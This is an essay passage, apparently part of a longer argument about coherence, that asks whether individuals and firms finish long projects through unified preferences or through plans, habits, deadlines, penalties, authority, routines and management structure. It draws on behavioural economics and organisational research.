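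None of these studies measured whether consistent people finish more long projects, which is the outcome that matters for this dispute. Wealth is a distant substitute, because people also acquire it through inheritance, house prices and luck. Grimstad and Jørgensen came somewhat closer, because their developers had earlier completed real programming tasks, so they could check whether steadier estimates were more accurate. The correlation between inconsistency and error was −0.3, the opposite of what one would expect, but it became 0.4 when they left out one developer, whose estimates were the steadiest and missed by a median of 81 percent. Seven people are too few to support a conclusion, and their estimates were judgments rather than preferences.

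A direct test would measure how consistently engineers or managers make choices about their own projects, such as whether they rank the same designs differently when the description changes, and then track whether the projects are completed or abandoned. It would also need to compare people of similar ability who work under similar supervision. Otherwise, a success due to a good project manager could be mistaken for an effect of the engineer's consistency.

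## How plans, habits and deadlines carry one worker through a long project

A worker on a long project has many chances to change her mind, even when nothing about the project has changed. Economists usually explain such reversals by present bias. Many people with this bias still finish their projects, helped by devices that range from private resolutions to contract clauses.

### A report that always looks better tomorrow

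In the usual model of present bias, a person counts today's costs and benefits in full and multiplies everything later by a fraction $\beta$, which is below 1. Suppose an engineer has a $\beta$ of 0.6. She has to write a test report, which costs her 10 in effort on the day she writes it and pays her 15 some weeks later. Writing it today is worth

$$-10 + 0.6 \times 15 = -1.$$

If she writes it tomorrow, both the effort and the pay lie in the future, so today that plan looks worth

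$$0.6 \times (15 - 10) = 3.$$

She therefore puts off the report, planning to write it the next day. The next day she faces the same two numbers and puts it off again, and because this repeats every day, she never writes it.

Now suppose her client fines her on the spot if she misses today's milestone. Waiting is then worth 3 minus the fine, so writing the report today is the better choice if the fine is above 4. Her preferences haven't changed, and she would go back to waiting if the client dropped the fine. If the client charged the fine at the end of the month instead, it would have to exceed 6.67, because she would multiply it by 0.6 too.

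Higher pay would not get the report written today. If the effort is $c$ and the pay is $R$, waiting beats acting by

$$0.6(R - c) - (-c + 0.6R) = 0.4c.$$

The pay cancels out. Doubling it would make the report more attractive on every day equally, and tomorrow would still look better by 4.

All this assumes that the engineer believes she will write the report tomorrow. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) call such people naive, and those who foresee their own future self-control problems sophisticated. A sophisticated engineer knows that tomorrow will look just like today, so she sees that if she doesn't write the report now, she never will. She still won't write it unprompted, because writing it today is worth −1 to her and never writing it is worth 0, but a fine just above 1 is enough to move her. If the reward for the report were 18, writing it today would be worth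 0.8, and she would need no fine if she expected otherwise to put it off forever. The naive engineer would keep waiting, because writing it tomorrow would seem to be worth 4.8. Rabin and O'Donoghue conclude that when the burden of a task is immediate, a small present bias can do severe harm only to naive people.

In an experiment, Cerrone and Lades (2017), in *Sophisticated and naïve procrastination*, found the opposite of this prediction. They sorted participants into types and had them do a task on one of three dates. The sophisticated participants, who knew about their own bias, did it significantly later than the naive ones, so this knowledge may not be much of a remedy.

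The problem grows when a project has many steps. Suppose the engineer has twenty steps of one day each and a single due date forty days away. For the first twenty days, waiting one more day doesn't endanger the deadline, so she can keep putting off the start. After that she must complete a step every day, with no time left for a failed test or a late supplier. According to the model, fines for missed milestones should make her start sooner.

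### Plans that close a question

The worker might not need a fine if she could stop asking herself each morning whether to wait until tomorrow. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions serve largely to settle such questions. A person can want both to go to a concert and to stay at home. Once she intends to go, she stops comparing the two evenings, works out how to get there, and turns down a dinner at the same hour. Her desires may still conflict, but her plans should fit together, because she and other people build further plans on them.

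On this account, the engineer with three bracket designs can finish even if his preferences remain cyclic. He settles on B in the first week and does not reopen the question when someone mentions A in the fourth. Similarly, an engineer who has settled on Friday for the test report does not compare −1 with 3 when Friday comes.

Bratman argues that people need plans because they have little time to think and cannot weigh everything again at every moment. So a person can reasonably have a policy of seldom reconsidering her plans, even if she would occasionally have done better to think again. Plans can also be partial, so the engineer can settle on B and choose the bolts later.

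Like the design freeze, an intention of this kind must still allow changes when important new information arrives. In a 1988 paper with David Israel and Martha Pollack, Bratman described a design for an artificial planner in which a filter discards options that clash with its existing plans, while an override lets some of them be considered anyway. The override is hard to set, because it should respond to a failed test but not to a passing thought.

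Bratman's account is philosophical, and the evidence that private plans limit present bias is indirect. Bisin and Hyndman (2019), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students at New York University to alphabetize long lists of words. Some had a week to do one list, and others had two weeks to do three. The researchers classed students as present-biased if their survey answers resembled those of students who had chosen binding deadlines for themselves. The present-biased students finished later than the rest when they had one list, but not when they had three.

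Bisin and Hyndman suggest that a series of tasks prompts people to manage themselves, for example with mental deadlines and advance planning. This is a plausible guess at best, because they did not observe any such planning and only 26 of the students with a single list fell into the present-biased group. More important for the argument about long projects, even with one list, the present-biased students had caught up by the end of the week and completed about as many lists as the others, so their bias delayed them but apparently did not make them fail.

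### If-then plans and habits

Bratman's planner has to remember on Friday what she settled on Monday, and then get started. Psychologists have studied a kind of plan that helps with both, called an *implementation intention*, which has the form "if situation Y arises, then I will do X". The engineer might decide that when she sits down after lunch on Friday, she will open the report and write the first paragraph. Because she has tied the action to a cue, she has less to decide when Friday comes.

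Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of if-then plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). On average, people who made these plans did 0.65 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. If results follow a normal curve, the typical person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one. Researchers have since run many more tests, and across 642 of them, average effects range from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects are larger when people rehearse the plan and when they are highly motivated to reach the goal.

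Breitwieser and Reinelt, in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, also find a benefit, but results differed widely between studies, and they call for more rigorous methods. The effects were stronger in studies of younger children and of children with ADHD, two groups that generally find it harder to control their own behavior. Together with the result on motivation, this suggests that an if-then plan helps people act on a goal they already have but does little to give them one. The engineer would still have to want the report written, at least when she makes the plan.

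Soares's point that no plan can list every surprise in advance applies to if-then plans too. But one cue can cover a whole class of surprises. A worker can plan "If any test fails, I will stop drawing and call the structural engineer" without foreseeing which test will fail or why. The plan brings the problem to the right person, who still has to solve it.

A habit needs even less thought than an if-then plan, because repetition has linked a situation to an action so that the situation triggers the action without a new decision. An engineer who always logs a test result before leaving the bench does not consider leaving it until tomorrow. Practice also reduces the effort the action takes. In the model, the advantage of waiting over acting is 0.4 times the effort, so if practice cuts the effort from 10 to 1, that advantage falls from 4 to 0.4. A colleague's mild annoyance might then be enough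 of a penalty to prevent the delay.

Habits form slowly. In *How are habits formed* (2010), Phillippa Lally and colleagues had volunteers repeat a new daily action, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch. The action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Most of the habits that help with a twelve-week (84-day) project must therefore come from earlier projects, which may be part of what employers pay for when they hire experienced people.

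Habits cannot cover steps that are new. If bracket B cracks in week five, the engineer may record the failure and tell the client out of habit, but she cannot rely on habit to decide what to draw next. Habit can even do harm if she continues her usual routine after the reason for it has gone. When people must revise a project's plan as they go, habits can take care of the repeated steps and leave her more attention for the rest.

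### Deadlines after a retraction

Deadlines are the device people think of first, but the evidence for them has recently become much weaker. *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (2002), was the standard reference for more than twenty years. *Psychological Science* retracted it on September 2, 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). In one of the paper's experiments, 60 students each had three weeks to correct three error-filled texts. Supposedly, students with weekly deadlines made 136 corrections on average, and students with only a final deadline made 71.

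Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) had published an analysis of the original data file in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*. Among the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 had a "twin" who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three texts. A student's performance on one text barely predicted his performance on the next. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they showed that someone had changed the final grades of 13 students in the paper's other main experiment, which compared two sections of an executive course. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepted that much or all of the data is false and asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely has said that his records and memory are not sufficient to answer the questions about the data.

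The false data do not show that deadlines are useless, so the case for deadlines depends on other experiments. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people, who earned 20 cents for each error they found and lost $2 for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some could set their own, and some had only a final deadline. The three groups did not differ detectably in errors found, days late or money earned. People with evenly spaced deadlines handed in the largest share of their texts, 52 percent, but the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. An earlier run with 120 people gave much the same results.

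Any effect of deadlines is probably far smaller than the original paper reported. Hyndman and Bisin call it negligible in the published version of their replication, but their sample may have been too small to show that. They chose their sample size using the original data, in which the effect was very large, at about 2.5 standard deviations. An experiment with some 40 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly the average benefit that Gollwitzer and Sheeran found for if-then plans, but it could easily miss a smaller one.

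In two other experiments, people with intermediate deadlines finished less often. In one of them, Bisin and Hyndman's word-list experiment, students who had three lists to do received $15 for each list they finished on time and could not hand in a list after its deadline.

| Intermediate deadlines | Share of lists completed |
|---|---|
| None | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced, set by the researchers | 40.6% |
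| Chosen by the students | 36.8% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant. Hyndman and Bisin also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, in which students earned $95 if they logged 75 hours of study in five weeks, and nothing if they fell short. Over 60 percent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40 percent did when they also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

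The simple model leaves out two things that help explain these results. First, it assumes that a task takes the same effort every day, but a report that takes 10 units of effort in an ordinary week may take 30 in the week of an exam. A worker who is free to wait can choose a good day, and a strict deadline in the wrong week removes that choice. Second, the model assumes that the work goes right the first time. The students with word lists often made mistakes, and the software flagged a list as wrong without showing where the error was. Those who started within a few hours of a deadline had less than a 50 percent chance of finishing, compared with at least 70 percent for those who started a week or more ahead. Failure also carried over to later tasks, as 92 percent of the students who gave up on the first list never attempted the second.

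The details of a deadline matter. In both experiments, students who missed an intermediate deadline permanently lost money, and in the study experiment they lost all of it. A client who fines an engineer for a late milestone but still accepts the report puts pressure on her without wasting her work. This seems better for a long project, where some steps will go wrong, but the proofreading experiment used mild fines of this kind and found no clear benefit either.

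When people can extend their own deadlines, procrastination can delay their work. *Self-Regulation of Slippery Deadlines* (Steel, Taras and colleagues, 2022) examined Canadian labor arbitrators, who settle disputes between employers and unions and can often put off their own due dates. An arbitrator's general tendency to procrastinate predicted delays about as well as the complexity of the case did. This evidence bears more directly on the first premise than the evidence from putts or lottery tickets, because it concerns experienced professionals and their main work. However, a tendency to procrastinate is not quite the same as present bias, and the study measured how late arbitrators were, not whether they failed to finish.

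In the student experiments, participants without intermediate deadlines completed fewer than half of their word lists, though they had put their chance of finishing all three at between 83 and 90 percent. The pay was small, nobody was waiting for the lists, and students who quit lost nothing beyond the pay. Professionals usually have much more at stake, so if they finish their projects much more often, private resolve is unlikely to be the whole reason.

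### Workers who chose a possible pay cut

*Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) provides better evidence for a penalty, from a 13-month experiment at a data entry business in Mysore, India. Workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly. On some days, they could also set themselves a target. If they missed it, they earned half the usual rate on everything they had entered that day, and they got no bonus for reaching it.

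A worker with consistent preferences has no reason to accept such terms, since they pay the same as the ordinary contract or less at every level of output. Yet workers set themselves a target 36 percent of the time. A present-biased worker who knows about her bias has a good reason to set one. In the evening she wants to work hard the next day, but she expects to want to take it easy when the time comes. Like the client's fine, the threat of half pay gives her an incentive to work hard anyway.

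The offer raised average output by 2 percent, which implies a rise of about 6 percent among the workers who accepted it. Kaur and colleagues also varied the ordinary rate of pay to estimate what raise would have the same effect. A third more pay per field raised output by 11 percent, so a raise of about 18 percent would produce the same 6 percent increase. They conclude that workers gave their future pay at least 18 percent more weight, relative to the effort, when they chose the target than when they did the work. For the engineer, this would mean a $\beta$ of about 0.85 or lower.

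The same workers also showed present bias in how their output changed over the pay week. The researchers paid everyone weekly but randomly assigned people to different paydays, and output rose by 8 percent from the start of a worker's pay week to its end. Workers whose output rose most on paydays were 49 percent more likely to choose a target, and the offer of a target raised their output by 9 percent. This link is hard to explain without some form of present bias, but the simplest version of the model does not fit perfectly. It predicts a jump in effort on payday itself, when pay is no longer delayed, but the researchers saw a steady climb through the week. It also predicts that workers will be keener on a target the evening before a workday than that morning, but they were about equally keen.

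The experiment shows that a penalty can get more work out of a person whose preferences reverse, and that some people will ask for one. It does not show whether a year of daily targets would produce a finished bridge. Data entry has no dependent steps and no plan to revise, and each target lasted one day. Someone planning a bridge would first have to decide what each day's target should be.

### Who wants the penalty?

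A defender of unified preferences could argue that the commitment devices used by the workers in Mysore are evidence of a steady will rather than a substitute for one. A worker who sets herself a target in the evening wants to work hard the next day, but she expects a passing reluctance to stop her unless she faces a penalty. She therefore has a preference about which of her preferences she should act on. If she has it every evening, it is stable, and the penalty only helps her act on it. Much the same argument applies to people who make if-then plans or resolve not to reopen a question.

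This objection is partly right. Wertenbroch points out that people have wanted such devices in many settings, regardless of how the devices affected performance. In the proofreading replication, about 93 percent of those who could set themselves an early deadline did so for the first text. People who choose a device usually want the task done. But a steady wish to finish one report is project-level consistency, which Soares's argument requires anyway. It does not give the engineer one consistent ranking that also governs her diet, savings and other projects.

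Whether people choose a commitment device is also a poor guide to what they steadily prefer. Workers in Mysore set targets on some days and not on others, perhaps because illness or a slow network made a target riskier. In the word-list experiment, students who gave themselves binding deadlines completed fewer lists than those who declined them. Bisin and Hyndman think students underestimated their own self-control and overestimated their chances of recovering from a mistake. A student can choose a deadline because she has misjudged herself, even if her deeper preferences are no more unified than anyone else's.

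Many people never choose the devices that keep them at work. On some days, Kaur and colleagues set the workers' targets for them. The two higher targets raised output by about 4 and 6 percent, but workers missed them often enough that their earnings did not clearly rise. The engineer's fine also works just as well if she resents it. In *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements* (2010), Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan argue that self-control problems help explain many ordinary features of employment. Fixed hours and assembly lines, for example, mean that workers don't have to decide when or how fast to work.

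Some people who take a job on these terms probably want the discipline. In a survey at the end of the Mysore experiment, 73 percent of workers agreed that rules against absence would be good because the rules would help them come to work more often. Others want the wage and put up with the rules. Kaur and colleagues argue that if employers can't tell which applicants are present-biased, even applicants without the bias may have to accept strict terms, so signing the contract is weak evidence that a worker wants them.

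The objection therefore explains the worker who sets her own target and the engineer who keeps to her own plan, but not the worker who meets her employer's target or the engineer who writes her report on Friday only because the client would fine her for a late one. In those cases someone else has to care enough about the deadline to enforce it. On a long project the enforcer is usually a firm, whose members may want different things.

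## How firms pursue goals their members do not share

Firms carry out most long projects, so the argument's first premise has to hold for firms as well as individual workers. It can hold for a firm even if every employee is perfectly consistent.

### Three managers and a pump

Suppose three managers must decide what a project to build a new pump should put first: early delivery, high quality or low cost.

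| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | Speed | Quality | Cost |
| Chief engineer | Quality | Cost | Speed |
| Finance manager | Cost | Speed | Quality |

Sales and finance prefer speed to quality, sales and engineering prefer quality to cost, and engineering and finance prefer cost to speed. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the engineer with three bracket designs, although no individual manager's preferences do. This is called Condorcet's paradox, after the eighteenth-century French thinker who described it.

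If any manager could call a new vote at any time, the three could keep changing priorities throughout the project. A fixed agenda prevents this by having the managers vote on two options, then vote between the winner and the third, and then close the question.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or quality | Speed | Speed or cost | Cost |
| Quality or cost | Quality | Quality or speed | Speed |
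| Cost or speed | Cost | Cost or quality | Quality |

The managers always reach a decision, but whichever option comes up last wins. A chairman who wants low cost can get it by leaving that option out until the second vote.

Managers who see this coming may vote against their own preferences. In the first order, the sales manager knows that speed would later lose to cost, her last choice, so she does better to vote for quality, which would beat cost. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, many theorists have argued that such strategic voting considerably reduces the power of whoever sets the agenda, but the setter's power grows again under the wider range of agendas that real committees use. In the pump example, the chairman can still get any result he likes, because if all three managers think ahead, the three orders lead to quality, cost and speed respectively.

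*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a real flying club's choice of which aircraft to own. The researchers belonged to the club, had their own preferences about the fleet, and had a chance to shape the agenda. A few hundred options remained, and members were to choose among them by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers concluded that, within a range of circumstances, someone can apparently control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda, though they did not yet know how wide that range is.

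A fixed agenda can even produce a plan that everyone thinks is worse than another available plan. Suppose there is a fourth option, the quality plan with a less reliable supplier, which each manager ranks just below the quality plan. The managers first vote on speed against quality, and speed wins. Cost then beats speed. In the last vote, sales and engineering prefer the fourth option to cost, so it wins. All three managers prefer the original quality plan, which they eliminated in the first vote. This is a dominated choice of the kind described in coherence arguments, and the group makes it by following its own rules.

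A better voting rule cannot remove the problem altogether. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes as a generalization of Condorcet's paradox, covers any rule that combines people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. If the rule respects unanimous preferences, ranks any two options only by how members rank those two, and does not simply copy one member's ranking, then it cannot produce a consistent group ranking from some sets of individual rankings. A firm can guarantee consistency by letting one person decide.

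List and Pettit (2002) proved a parallel result for judgments in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. In one of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay raise to buy a safety device. Each of the three reasons for doing so has majority support, yet all three employees oppose giving up the raise.

Most real votes do not produce a cycle among the leading options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that in 86 percent of the elections it examined, one option beat every other by a majority. In another 8 percent, at least one option lost to none of the others. In the remaining 6 percent or so, every option lost to some other, as in the pump example. The collection includes Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities, so it is a poor guide to how often managers disagree in this way.

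But a firm can lack unified preferences without any voting cycle, for example when those in charge cannot agree. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2010) studied large, family-owned textile firms near Mumbai. In some, the directors disagreed about whether better management would pay off, or family squabbles among them paralyzed decisions. The firms in the study had typically been in business for 20 years.

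### Orders an employee will accept

Firms settle most disagreements by authority rather than by vote. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), Herbert Simon compared employment contracts with sales contracts, in which the buyer pays for a particular task. An employee instead takes a wage and lets the employer choose the task later, within limits that Simon called the worker's "area of acceptance".

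A made-up example shows the advantage of waiting. In January, a pump maker is equally likely to need someone in June to run tests or to make drawings. Whichever task it needs will be worth 100 to the firm, and the other 20. To make up for the effort, the worker would need at least 30 for testing and 34 for drawing.

If the firm and the worker sign a contract for testing in January, the firm gets 60 on average, which leaves 30 for them to share after subtracting the worker's effort. If the firm can choose the task in June, it gets 100 and the effort averages 32, which leaves 68. A wage of 40 makes the worker better off whichever task he gets. If the firm told him to spend June on an oil rig, a burden of 90 to him, he would refuse.

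This partly answers Soares's point that no plan can list every surprise in advance, because the contract lets the firm choose what the worker should do after a surprise has arrived. The worker only has to be willing to do any of a range of tasks for his wage, whether or not he cares about the pump.

However, somebody still has to choose the right task in June. If the same manager always makes that choice with one steady aim, authority has only shifted the need for steady preferences from the employees to her.

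The person at the top of a firm often makes fewer decisions than her position entitles her to make. In *Formal and Real Authority*, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole separate the right to make decisions from actual control over them. A well-informed boss picks the project she prefers, but a poorly informed one approves what her subordinate proposes because she fears that overruling him would lead to something worse. Baudry and Tinel add that employees gain power by developing skills and resources specific to the firm. On a pump project, the casing may therefore reflect the preferences of the engineer who understands casings, while the motor reflects someone else's.

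According to *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon's explanation of why people carry out their tasks comes down to training and loyalty as well as authority. Training fits the argument from human professionals well, since it makes people competent at their own tasks. Loyalty is harder to reconcile with the argument, because employees who have come to care about the firm's success share an aim, at least at work, and that aim may explain some of what looks like the effect of structure.

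### Taking goals one at a time

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition that can act even though its members have different aims and never fully settle their differences. They called this *quasi-resolution of conflict*. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* explores this idea, among others, in a model of two competing firms.

Firms manage competing goals partly by attending to one at a time. Managers push for speed when customers complain about late deliveries, then turn to quality when customers start returning faulty pumps. They have some idea of what is good enough for each goal and work on whichever one is falling short, so they don't have to work out how many days of delay a lower failure rate is worth.

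This lets people with different priorities keep working together, but it can be expensive. Suppose that in March, when everyone is worried about delivery, the firm pays $30,000 to finish a week sooner. In June, when everyone is worried about cost, it accepts a week's delay to save $10,000. The project is back on its old schedule and the firm has lost $20,000. If nothing but the managers' attention changed between the two decisions, the firm lost that money by reversing its own choice.

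Attending to one goal at a time is especially risky when early choices restrict later ones. If a team picks a cheap casing while thinking about cost and turns to quality only after the molds are made, it may have to start again. The team can avoid this by setting a limit for each goal at the start, such as delivery by June, a price under $900 and a failure rate under 2 percent. If some design meets all three limits, the managers can agree to build it and keep the project consistent without agreeing on which goal matters most.

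Cyert and March's other device is *slack*, the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep all its members in the coalition. Suppose the pump takes 40 weeks of work and the customer allows 46. The engineers use three of the spare weeks for another round of tests, and the sales manager uses the other three for a change the customer wants. If the customer allows only 43 weeks, there is time for only one of these, and the managers have to decide which matters more.

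Slack therefore prevents conflict but takes extra time and money. Since reliability as used here doesn't depend on either, a firm with plenty of slack could be very reliable and still finish its projects late and over budget. An AI developer who copied this arrangement would have to be willing to pay for the extra time.

### Routines as a truce

In *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) based their theory on routines rather than maximizing behavior. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as approving a design change. Routines store much of what a firm knows how to do, often in a form that is hard to write down.

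Nelson and Winter also described routine as a truce. The sales manager may believe that the engineers test too much, and the engineers may believe that she promises customers too much. While everyone follows the routine, neither side reopens the argument, because each could end up with less than it has now. The firm can therefore keep shipping pumps for years while they disagree.

*When truces collapse* followed such a truce in pricing decisions over time. The sales and marketing groups each had their own stable reading of the market. For small price changes, the routine let both groups act without agreeing on which reading was right. Large price changes put the truce at risk and exposed a hidden conflict over information and interests.

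This is a serious limit for long projects. If a bolt arrives two days late, managers can follow the routine for late parts. If a test shows that the pump's casing cracks, they may have to choose between a thicker casing, a later delivery and a higher price, which are questions the truce had kept them from reopening. Unless they have enough slack to avoid the choice, they need someone with the authority to make it.

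### A firm with no preferences of its own

In a 1976 article, Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that most organizations, including corporations, are "simply legal fictions", and described the corporation as a "nexus" of contracting relationships (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). On this view, a firm has no wants of its own, just as the wheat market has none. What people call the firm's behavior is the result of individuals pursuing what they want and making contracts with each other.

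A firm could be a set of contracts and still have unified preferences, because contracts can concentrate decisions as well as spread them out. A workshop with one owner and ten employees who do whatever she tells them is also a set of contracts, and all its choices could follow from her preferences. Gindis (2009) objects that contract theories of this kind either deny that the firm exists or reduce it to its parts. The first premise does not depend on whether this objection is correct, because it concerns a firm's choices, which researchers can study whatever a firm is.

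Jensen and Meckling's article has also encouraged the view that firms should have a single aim. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Against Corporate Contractualism* calls the nexus of contracts and the view of managers as the owners' agents the intellectual foundation of shareholder primacy, the doctrine that managers should run a company for its shareholders. A firm that fully followed this doctrine would be much closer to having unified preferences than Jensen and Meckling's picture of conflicting individuals suggests.

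### Programs that bid at random

These theories describe how structure could produce orderly results from people who disagree, but they don't measure how much structure contributes to those results. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) ran market experiments in which programs that bid at random replaced human traders. The programs did not seek profit, remember anything or learn. A budget rule prevented buyers from paying more than the goods were worth to them and sellers from accepting less than their costs.

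Gode and Sunder judged the results by the market's efficiency, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Suppose one buyer values an item at $10 and another at $6, while one seller can supply it for $4 and another for $8. The best result is a single trade between the $10 buyer and the $4 seller, for a gain of $6. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $8 seller, and the $6 buyer with the $4 seller, the total gain is only $4, so efficiency is 67 percent.

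In this example, the budget rule prevents a trade between the $6 buyer and the $8 seller, which would lose $2. It also makes the best match more likely, even if the traders aren't trying to trade well, because the $10 buyer can bid higher than the other buyer and the $4 seller can ask for less than the other seller.

With the budget rule, efficiency was close to 100 percent, nearly as high as with human traders. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

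Later simulations showed that the result also depended on a less obvious rule, under which each trade canceled all remaining bids and offers, so the programs had to keep making new ones. According to *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023), simulations with simple artificial traders show that some important market outcomes depend on traders' intelligence, while others hold up regardless of it. Still, the experiment is a clear example of an orderly market made up of programs that had no goals.

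In a market, every trade the budget rule allows is worthwhile or at least harmless by itself, and a bid that nobody accepts has almost no effect. A program can easily check a trade against the rule by comparing the price with a number it already has. Half a pump, however, is worth very little, and a pump project has no such check, because people can't always tell from one drawing whether it brings a working pump any closer. Programs that chose dimensions and materials at random, within a budget, would mostly produce scrap.

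The market also doesn't have to reach an outcome that anyone specified beforehand. Gode and Sunder could count any trade that increased the total gain as a success, but a customer who ordered a pump wants that pump. So the experiment shows that the right structure can replace good motives in some settings. It is much weaker evidence that structure can replace local competence on a project, or the judgment needed to revise a plan.

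### Better records in Indian weaving plants

*Does management matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues 2013) reports a trial that tested structure among employees of textile firms near Mumbai. The researchers gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with other plants. The trial covered 28 plants in 17 firms, which averaged about 270 employees each.

The consultants wanted the plants to adopt 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese manufacturing. Most concerned records, maintenance, stock, quality checks and supervision. Before the trial, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded quality defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard system for analyzing the records and acting on them.

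All the plants in the experiment received a one-month diagnosis with recommendations, but only the treatment plants received four more months of help carrying them out. This help raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year. A follow-up, *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues 2018), estimates that output rose 9.4 percent compared with the control firms and that profit rose by about $325,000 per plant per year, roughly doubling. The cloth had fewer defects, looms broke down less often, and the plants kept less yarn in stock.

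This is strong evidence that structure can improve a firm's results without first uniting its members' preferences. The consultants mainly changed what people recorded, who looked at the records and what happened next. They did not replace the quarreling families or make weavers care more about cloth. But they had to win over the directors, often by starting with the easiest changes in one part of the factory. The firms had also volunteered for the program and promised a day a week of senior managers' time. The trial therefore can't show what the same practices would do in a firm whose leaders did not care about them.

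The researchers returned in 2017 to see which practices had survived. This table gives the average share of the 38 practices in use.

| | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with full help | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with diagnosis only | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had kept more than half of their improvement, and the gap between the two groups was still large. The researchers estimated that the treatment firms by then also had 51 percent more looms per employee than they would have had without the help. A worker can look after more looms when the looms break down less often, so this suggests that the productivity gains lasted too. All these figures are uncertain, however, because the study included only 17 firms.

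Some of the structure in the plants apparently depended on particular people who kept it going. Between 2011 and 2017, the treatment plants dropped 16.7 percent of the practices, and more than half of those losses followed the arrival of a new plant manager. Across all the plants, firms also dropped practices when directors had less time for the plant.

Other practices did not need such a person. Fourteen of the 38 practices survived in every plant that adopted them. These included recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and maintaining looms before they broke. Plants were more likely to drop daily meetings about defects and written procedures displayed on the wall. The practices that lasted seem to be those with an obvious and fairly quick benefit. That is less encouraging for long projects, where a test or a careful record may not prove useful until months later.

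Weaving is a poor model of a long project in other ways. A plant makes similar cloth every day, and its managers see the results in days or weeks. The trial measured output and productivity, not whether anyone completed a difficult plan with many dependent steps. It supports the part of the third premise about structure improving results, but it provides little evidence on whether structure can keep a changing project on course.

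### Are firms more unified than the people in them?

A defender of unified preferences can accept that employees disagree and still argue that three features of firms make them act more consistently than most individuals do.

First, profit gives departments a common scale. If everyone at the pump maker knows that a week's delay costs $20,000, the sales manager and the engineer can agree to skip a $30,000 measure that saves a week, even if they disagree about the importance of speed. Second, a hierarchy can end a cycle. The chief executive can impose her own ranking on the three managers, and Arrow's theorem permits this kind of one-person rule. Third, firms that waste enough money go bankrupt, so the survivors should be those that contradict themselves least. If all this is true, the success of firms is evidence that unified preferences matter, and the disagreements among employees are irrelevant.

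The Indian firms do not fit this reading well. They had profit, hierarchy and the possibility of bankruptcy, but had not adopted practices that would have roughly doubled their profits without much capital. As NBER's *Does Management Matter?* notes, economists have typically believed competition will drive badly managed firms out of the market, but here it had not. Families gave senior posts only to relatives because they feared outsiders would steal, so a well-run firm could not easily expand and take business from the others. The number of male family members was by far the best predictor of a firm's size. The best-managed firm had only one plant because its founder had no brothers or sons.

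But this evidence doesn't refute the opposing reading. The researchers thought that many firms did not know about the practices or doubted they would be profitable, and a firm can pursue profit consistently without knowing how to earn more. Firms that face tougher competition may also be more unified.

Bankruptcy is a weaker argument for unified preferences than it first appears, even in tough markets. Creditors close a firm only when it runs out of money, and a pump maker with a good design can stay solvent even if its departments often contradict each other. This is especially true if its rivals are just as inconsistent, as competing golfers are about par. Competition should put more pressure on reversals that waste months of work. A firm can avoid those by staying consistent within each project, which it can achieve with a frozen design or a strict contract as well as with a single ranking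 of all its goals.

Researchers could separate the two readings by comparing how departments trade one goal against another. Suppose the engineers spend $40,000 to save a week on the pump while the purchasing department refuses to spend $5,000 to save the same week. The firm could have had the same delivery date for $35,000 less. If researchers found many such gaps, and the departments knew about each other's options, the firm's choices could not all follow one consistent ranking. If the gaps were rare even when managers disagreed, profit or hierarchy would seem to be unifying the departments. Asking people how coherent a firm seems would not be enough, because good routines can make a divided firm look single-minded.

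An experiment could also randomize the order in which management teams consider the same options. A team with one ranking should reach the same decision whatever the order. If the order often changed the outcome, as it does for the three pump managers, the team would be relying on its agenda to decide.

If a new chief executive with different priorities takes over halfway through a project, and contracts and routines keep the project on its original goal, then the project did not depend on the old chief executive's priorities. In the Indian follow-up, many practices disappeared when the plant manager left, which hints that some practices do depend on the person in charge. But managers were not replaced at random, and a plant that loses its manager may have other problems.

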